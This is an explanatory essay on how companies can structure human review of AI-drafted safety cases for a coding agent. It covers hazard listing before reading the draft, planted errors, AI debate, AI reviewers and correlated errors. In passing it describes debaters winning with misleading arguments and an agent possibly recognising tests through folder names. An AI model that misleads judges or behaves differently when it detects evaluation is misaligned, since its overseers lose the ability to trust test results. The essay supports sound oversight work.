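A company can change what reviewers see first, what help they get, who reviews alongside them and how it checks their work. Each change addresses a particular error, but most take time that reviewers could spend on the evidence. Researchers have tested several of these changes on people, though on tasks such as fact-checking and not on real safety cases.

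### Analysing the system before opening the draft

An AI draft can narrow a reviewer's search for hazards, so one remedy is for her to search before reading it. She receives the coding agent's list of permissions, a description of its tasks and access to its test environment, but not the 60-page draft. She writes down every hazard she can think of, then opens the draft and compares its hazards with hers. If she listed the leak of company code and the draft didn't, she has a defeater for any claim that the draft is complete.

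Two separate lists also let her estimate how many hazards both miss, by the same method as for the fallacies in the European airspace case. If she lists eight hazards, the draft lists twelve, and six appear on both, there are probably at least 16 in all, including at least two on neither list. She can make this estimate only if she writes her list before reading the draft.

Support for the procedure is mostly indirect. It comes from Siddique's untested model and from an essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, in which people gained more from extra time if they began without AI. Those who got AI late did badly when they had only ten minutes, so the procedure might not help in a very short review. Another drawback is that if the reviewer spends four hours on her own analysis, she has a quarter less time for everything else.

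### Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's

The same idea applies to single items, where the error is automation bias. The reviewer reads a transcript and records her verdict, her reason and her confidence before the screen shows the AI's grade. She can then change her verdict, but she has to explain why, and the company keeps both versions.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is one of the cognitive forcing functions that reduced but did not remove over-reliance in *To Trust or to Think*. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) suggests why an unaided verdict is useful. The study collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, many of which resemble safety work, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted. Some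 people worked alone, while others saw either three candidate answers from an AI model, with a reason for each, or a version of the task that a model had split into smaller parts and partly filled in.

| Help from AI | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the model was wrong, alone → with help | Change in accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – | – |
| Three candidate answers | 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
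| Task split into parts | 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Groups working without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed plans that really were unsafe, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for groups given the two kinds of help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish that the help caused the drop. Still, a company that shows reviewers the AI's answer from the start may get fewer of the corrections it employs them to make.

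### Judging the argument before learning who wrote it

To counter the effect of source labels, someone can remove the names of engineers and models from the safety case before the reviewer reads it. The reviewer writes down whether each step of the argument follows, then learns the sources before combining the results.

The best support for hiding the source from reviewers comes from the experiment on fallacious comments, in which people distinguished sound reasoning from bad most clearly when they saw no label. Only that group reported significantly lower confidence for fallacious comments than for sound ones, and the difference was small (3.82 against 3.93 out of 5). Nahar and colleagues didn't test what happens when people learn the source afterwards. A reviewer might then excuse a colleague's weak argument, which is a reason to record her judgement first. The procedure takes about an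 hour of clerical work, and it fails if she can guess the author from the style.

### Planting errors

A company doesn't normally know how many flaws its reviewers miss. An engineer can estimate this by editing violations into copies of 20 clean transcripts, keeping a list of them, and mixing them in with the real transcripts. The reviewer knows that some transcripts are fake but not which ones. If she catches 12 of the 20, her catch rate is about 60%. If she also finds three real violations, there were probably about five, so she missed about two.

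Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Even a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could have a true detection rate as low as 74%. A company would therefore need to combine results from many reviews. The estimate will also be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, which seems likely for mistakes that no person would think to plant.

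The same method can test for omissions. The engineer deletes one of the draft's twelve hazards from the reviewer's copy and sees whether she notices.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real flaws are rare. A similar method worked in visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. For safety work, the *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists how to help auditors who review material that is nearly all fine as an open problem. The method requires reading time (100 minutes for 20 transcripts at five minutes each) and the engineer's work. Someone must also remove the planted errors afterward, because a single planted violation left in the evidence would make a true claim look false.

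### Showing evidence and leaving out the verdict

AI can help reviewers without telling them the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which online participants checked the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

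The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only showing people the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With this help, people did better when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

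When people with this evidence voted on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because the comparison group had worked without help in an earlier round, and anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again. Later, after practice had raised the accuracy of unaided individuals to 82.7% over the whole set, the quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than no help did.

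Whether dividing the work by confidence helps also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Choosing the correct answer whenever either people or the Sonnet model had it would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone, so people were right on some items that Sonnet got wrong, but the rules couldn't reliably identify those items.

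For the coding agent, the reviewer could see the log lines that show file changes, with the grade hidden. She would not have to search for them, but she would still have to decide for herself.

### Debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Debate is a remedy for one-sided persuasion. Someone who reads only the case for safety may never see the best objection, so the second debater's task is to find it.

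In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Each person judged whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. For comparison, they also took part in "consultancy", in which a single AI argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random. A session took about 11 minutes.

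| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The advantage of debate was clear for people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the difference between the two final scores could be due to chance. Although all the judges had written down a first judgement, they abandoned a correct one in 71 of the 140 sessions in which a consultant argued against it. A company that collects first judgements should therefore look at them separately and not rely on reviewers to stand by them.

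The comparison with debate puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The detailed results imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If people reacted in the same way to a better consultant, one that was right 70% of the time would match debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would beat it, with judges reaching 79% accuracy. So a reliable adviser may be more useful than a debate. But an AI system that a company has asked to write a safety case will argue that the system under review is safe whether or not it is. It will be right only as often as the systems it defends are safe, and debate offers the most protection when many of them are unsafe.

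Later evidence favours debate, but it is weaker than it looks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But the debate group began below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by about nine points. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance.

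Debate seems to help more reliably when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier research describes two studies of debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy in this setting. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. When the debaters have no extra information, debate has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly. The DeepMind fact-checkers tried a one-round version, showing people two opposing AI analyses of each difficult sentence. It neither helped nor hurt, and people did significantly better with the quotations alone.

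A reviewer with 2,000 transcripts and two days is in a similar position to Michael's judges. She has access to the transcripts but can't read them all, and a debater can quote the line that matters. At 11 minutes per claim, she could hear 87 debates if she did nothing else.

### One claim or a body of evidence

Debate works best for questions that one side can settle by pointing to specific evidence. If the question is whether the agent altered another team's file in a particular task, the critic can quote the log entry and the reviewer can look it up.

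The earlier example of ten positive test results contains no such entry. Every result is genuine, so ten separate debates would correctly uphold all ten. A reviewer who then treated the results as independent would still be far too confident, because all ten tests assume that the agent can't tell a test from real work. To correct her, a debater would have to name this shared assumption. The reviewer would then have to estimate how likely it is to be false, and neither debater can quote a line that gives that probability.

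Debaters may not mention a doubtful assumption at all. Experimenters usually use two copies of the same model, and if that model doesn't recognise the assumption as doubtful, neither copy will raise it. A large body of evidence also gives a dishonest debater more opportunity to mislead. AISI describes early human experiments by OpenAI in which debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers have since designed prover-estimator debate to avoid the problem of hidden flaws, but AISI still lists a test with human participants as future work.

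The reviewer could ask for a debate about the shared assumption, namely whether the agent can recognise these tests. This is a single claim, and the debaters may have evidence to quote, such as a revealing file name. She would then have to apply the answer to all ten results herself. Carro and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by asking some people about a claim related to the one they had seen debated. Those people were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

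### AI systems as reviewers

A model can read a whole safety case in minutes, so it could help reviewers who are short of time. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review four assurance cases, the broader type of argument that includes safety cases. People had written all four. Two covered parts of automated cars, one covered an infusion pump, and one covered the security of messaging software. They were small, with 24 to 76 elements each, whereas the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages.

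The models looked for problems such as unsupported claims and unclear wording, and rated each case from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors). Their average ratings were close together, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they barely agreed on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Because the ratings were clustered, these values somewhat exaggerate the disagreement.

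One co-author scored all 960 reviews, without an answer key, for how informative, coherent and useful they were. With detailed instructions, the models scored close to the top for informativeness, but they all sometimes made things up, such as parts of the argument that didn't exist. One model correctly pointed out that the argument gave no evidence for its claim that the pump's designers had dealt with the risk of overdose. This was useful, although an ordinary program can also find a claim with no evidence attached. Two of the cases contained duplicate labels, which are easy to verify, and the models didn't always list them all. The models worked from the text of the arguments, so the study doesn't show whether they could tell good test evidence from bad. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the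 models' reviews.

AI reviewers do seem to resist one human error. Nahar and colleagues gave the comments from their experiment to three models with the same five descriptions of the source. No two labels produced significantly different ratings of the reasoning. The models were not better judges than people in general, however:

| Judge | Average rating of sound comments | Average rating of fallacious comments | Gap |
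|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |
| People, human label | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

People who saw no label distinguished good reasoning from bad more sharply than any of the models did, but the models were more consistent. The models were also more lenient towards arguments from nature or tradition, while people were more lenient towards hasty generalisations, so a person and a model could catch some of each other's mistakes.

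### When the reviewing model shares the author's blind spots

A second reviewer adds less the more its errors overlap with the first one's. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both sources are wrong on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, two models from different companies, and 0.41 between people and a model.

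Suppose an AI grader gets 10% of transcripts wrong and the second grader has the same error rate. If each grade is simply "violation" or "no violation", the second grader gives the right answer on this share of the first one's mistakes:

| Correlation between their errors | First grader's mistakes that the second gets right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.41 (a person and a model in Shi's data) | 53% |
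| 0.60 (two companies' models in Shi's data) | 36% |
| 1 | 0% |

These correlations come from other tasks, so the middle rows are only a rough guide. Two copies of one model probably overlap more than models from different companies.

Another copy of the same model can still catch mistakes that happen in one run but not another, as well as contradictions and missing references. Disagreement between copies is also a useful warning, since the DeepMind fact-checker's verdict was much more likely to be wrong when its 50 attempts disagreed with one another. But even when the attempts mostly agreed, about 8% of the verdicts were wrong, and running the model another 50 times would probably not have revealed which ones.

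Having a copy of the model review its draft does almost nothing to check assumptions that the model always makes. If the drafting model missed that a file name revealed the test, a reviewer built on the same model may miss it too. A company can reduce the problem by using another developer's model, but it would then have to share confidential material with a competitor. It can also give the reviewer a question that the drafting model didn't consider, such as what the agent could infer from each file name.

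### Several reviewers

Pooling people's judgements reduces errors that they don't share. Suppose each reviewer is right about 70% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. Now suppose half of each person's mistakes are ones that everybody makes. Three reviewers still reach 78%, but eleven reach only 84%, and no number of reviewers can get past 85%. A company that tried three reviewers and saw an improvement could wrongly expect the improvement to continue.

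In the DeepMind experiments, a vote among people given quotations was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of their judges' majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after a debate. Giving more weight to confident judges resulted in 65.3% accuracy. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Reviewers should therefore write down their verdicts separately before they meet.

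The effect of a lack of variety is clearer among AI judges. When panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The accuracy of panels made up of five different models with varied personas rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, members in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers had instructed about half of the judges to start from a false belief, so these figures show how discussion changes opinions, not how accurate the models normally are.

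Pooling the judgments of two reviewers doubles the hours of review. The second reviewer helps most if her background differs from the first one's.

### Breaking the case into parts

Splitting a safety case into smaller claims helps if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole. For example, "Did the agent change any file that wasn't on the list?" is easier to answer than "Is the agent safe?" But some claims, such as whether the tests resemble real work, are as hard to judge separately as they were in the full argument.

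Someone also has to put the parts back together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain that the right way to do this depends on how the parts relate. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in one part and 90% confident in another:

| How the parts relate | Rule | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion needs both, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |
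| They support the same conclusion by independent methods | Multiply the doubts (5% × 10%) and subtract from 100% | 99.5% |
| The weaker one covers only what the stronger one already covers | Take the higher confidence | 95% |
| They cover separate shares of the risk, here 60% and 40% | Take the weighted average | 93% |

Suppose a reviewer has 5% doubt about one piece of evidence and 10% doubt about another, and the two are independent. Her doubt about the claim they support is 0.5% if either piece is enough to establish it, but 14.5% if both are needed. A diagram may show two boxes beneath the claim in each case, so she has to work out for herself which case applies.

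Bloomfield and Rushby also require the reviewer to judge whether the parts are independent. If she is 90% sure of that, they multiply 99.5% by 0.9 and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% she had from the stronger part alone, because the rule counts the case where the two methods are related as zero. A less strict calculation would use the stronger part's 95% in that case, giving 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The strict rule guards against overconfidence, but a reviewer who applied it mechanically could lower her confidence after receiving good new evidence.

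Splitting a task between an AI and people can go wrong when the AI decides the split. The method Shi and colleagues used was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on one dataset of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### The two-day review with these procedures

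The reviewer of the coding agent can't do everything in 16 hours. One possible plan is:

| Step | Hours | Error it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists hazards from the agent's permissions and tasks, with the draft unopened | 3 | Omissions | Siddique's untested model; one essay experiment |
| Judges 24 transcripts before seeing the AI's grades: 14 that the grader was unsure about, five random ones and five with planted violations | 2 | Automation bias; unknown catch rate | Experiments on other tasks |
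| Reads the argument with names removed and judges each step in writing | 3 | Source labels | One experiment with short comments |
| Learns the sources, then compares her hazards and verdicts with the AI's | 1 | Anchoring | None for this step alone |
| Runs a script that lists every file the agent changed in all 2,000 tasks | 1 | Missed violations | Checks the claim directly |
| Investigates whether the agent could recognise the tests | 2 | Shared assumptions | Follows from the arithmetic of correlated evidence |
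| Hears a debate on one disputed transcript | 1 | One-sided persuasion | Two experiments with lay judges; a third found no benefit |
| Reads objections from another developer's model | 1 | Blind spots of the drafting model | Measured overlap of errors on other tasks |
| Combines the parts and writes her decision | 2 | Counting related evidence twice | Probability theory |

An engineer also has to remove the names, plant the violations and set up the debate, which might take another day. If the company can afford a second reviewer, that person should follow the same plan and not speak to the first reviewer until both have written their decisions.

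The reviewer learns little about the other 1,976 transcripts by reading 24, so the script is the main check for missed violations. The five planted violations give only a rough measure of her accuracy, because even if she catches them all, her true catch rate could be as low as 55%. The company would learn more by combining the results of its next 20 reviews.

Suppose the script finds no violations and she catches four of the five planted violations. The leak of company code is on her own list but missing from the draft. On Tuesday she finds that every test task sits in a folder called "eval", so the agent may have detected that it was being tested. She has no time to rename the folders and repeat the 2,000 tasks. The clean results may be accurate, but she can't say they apply to the company's real work. She rejects the claim as written and approves a narrower use. Until someone reruns the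 tests, the agent will work on a copy of the code, without internet access.
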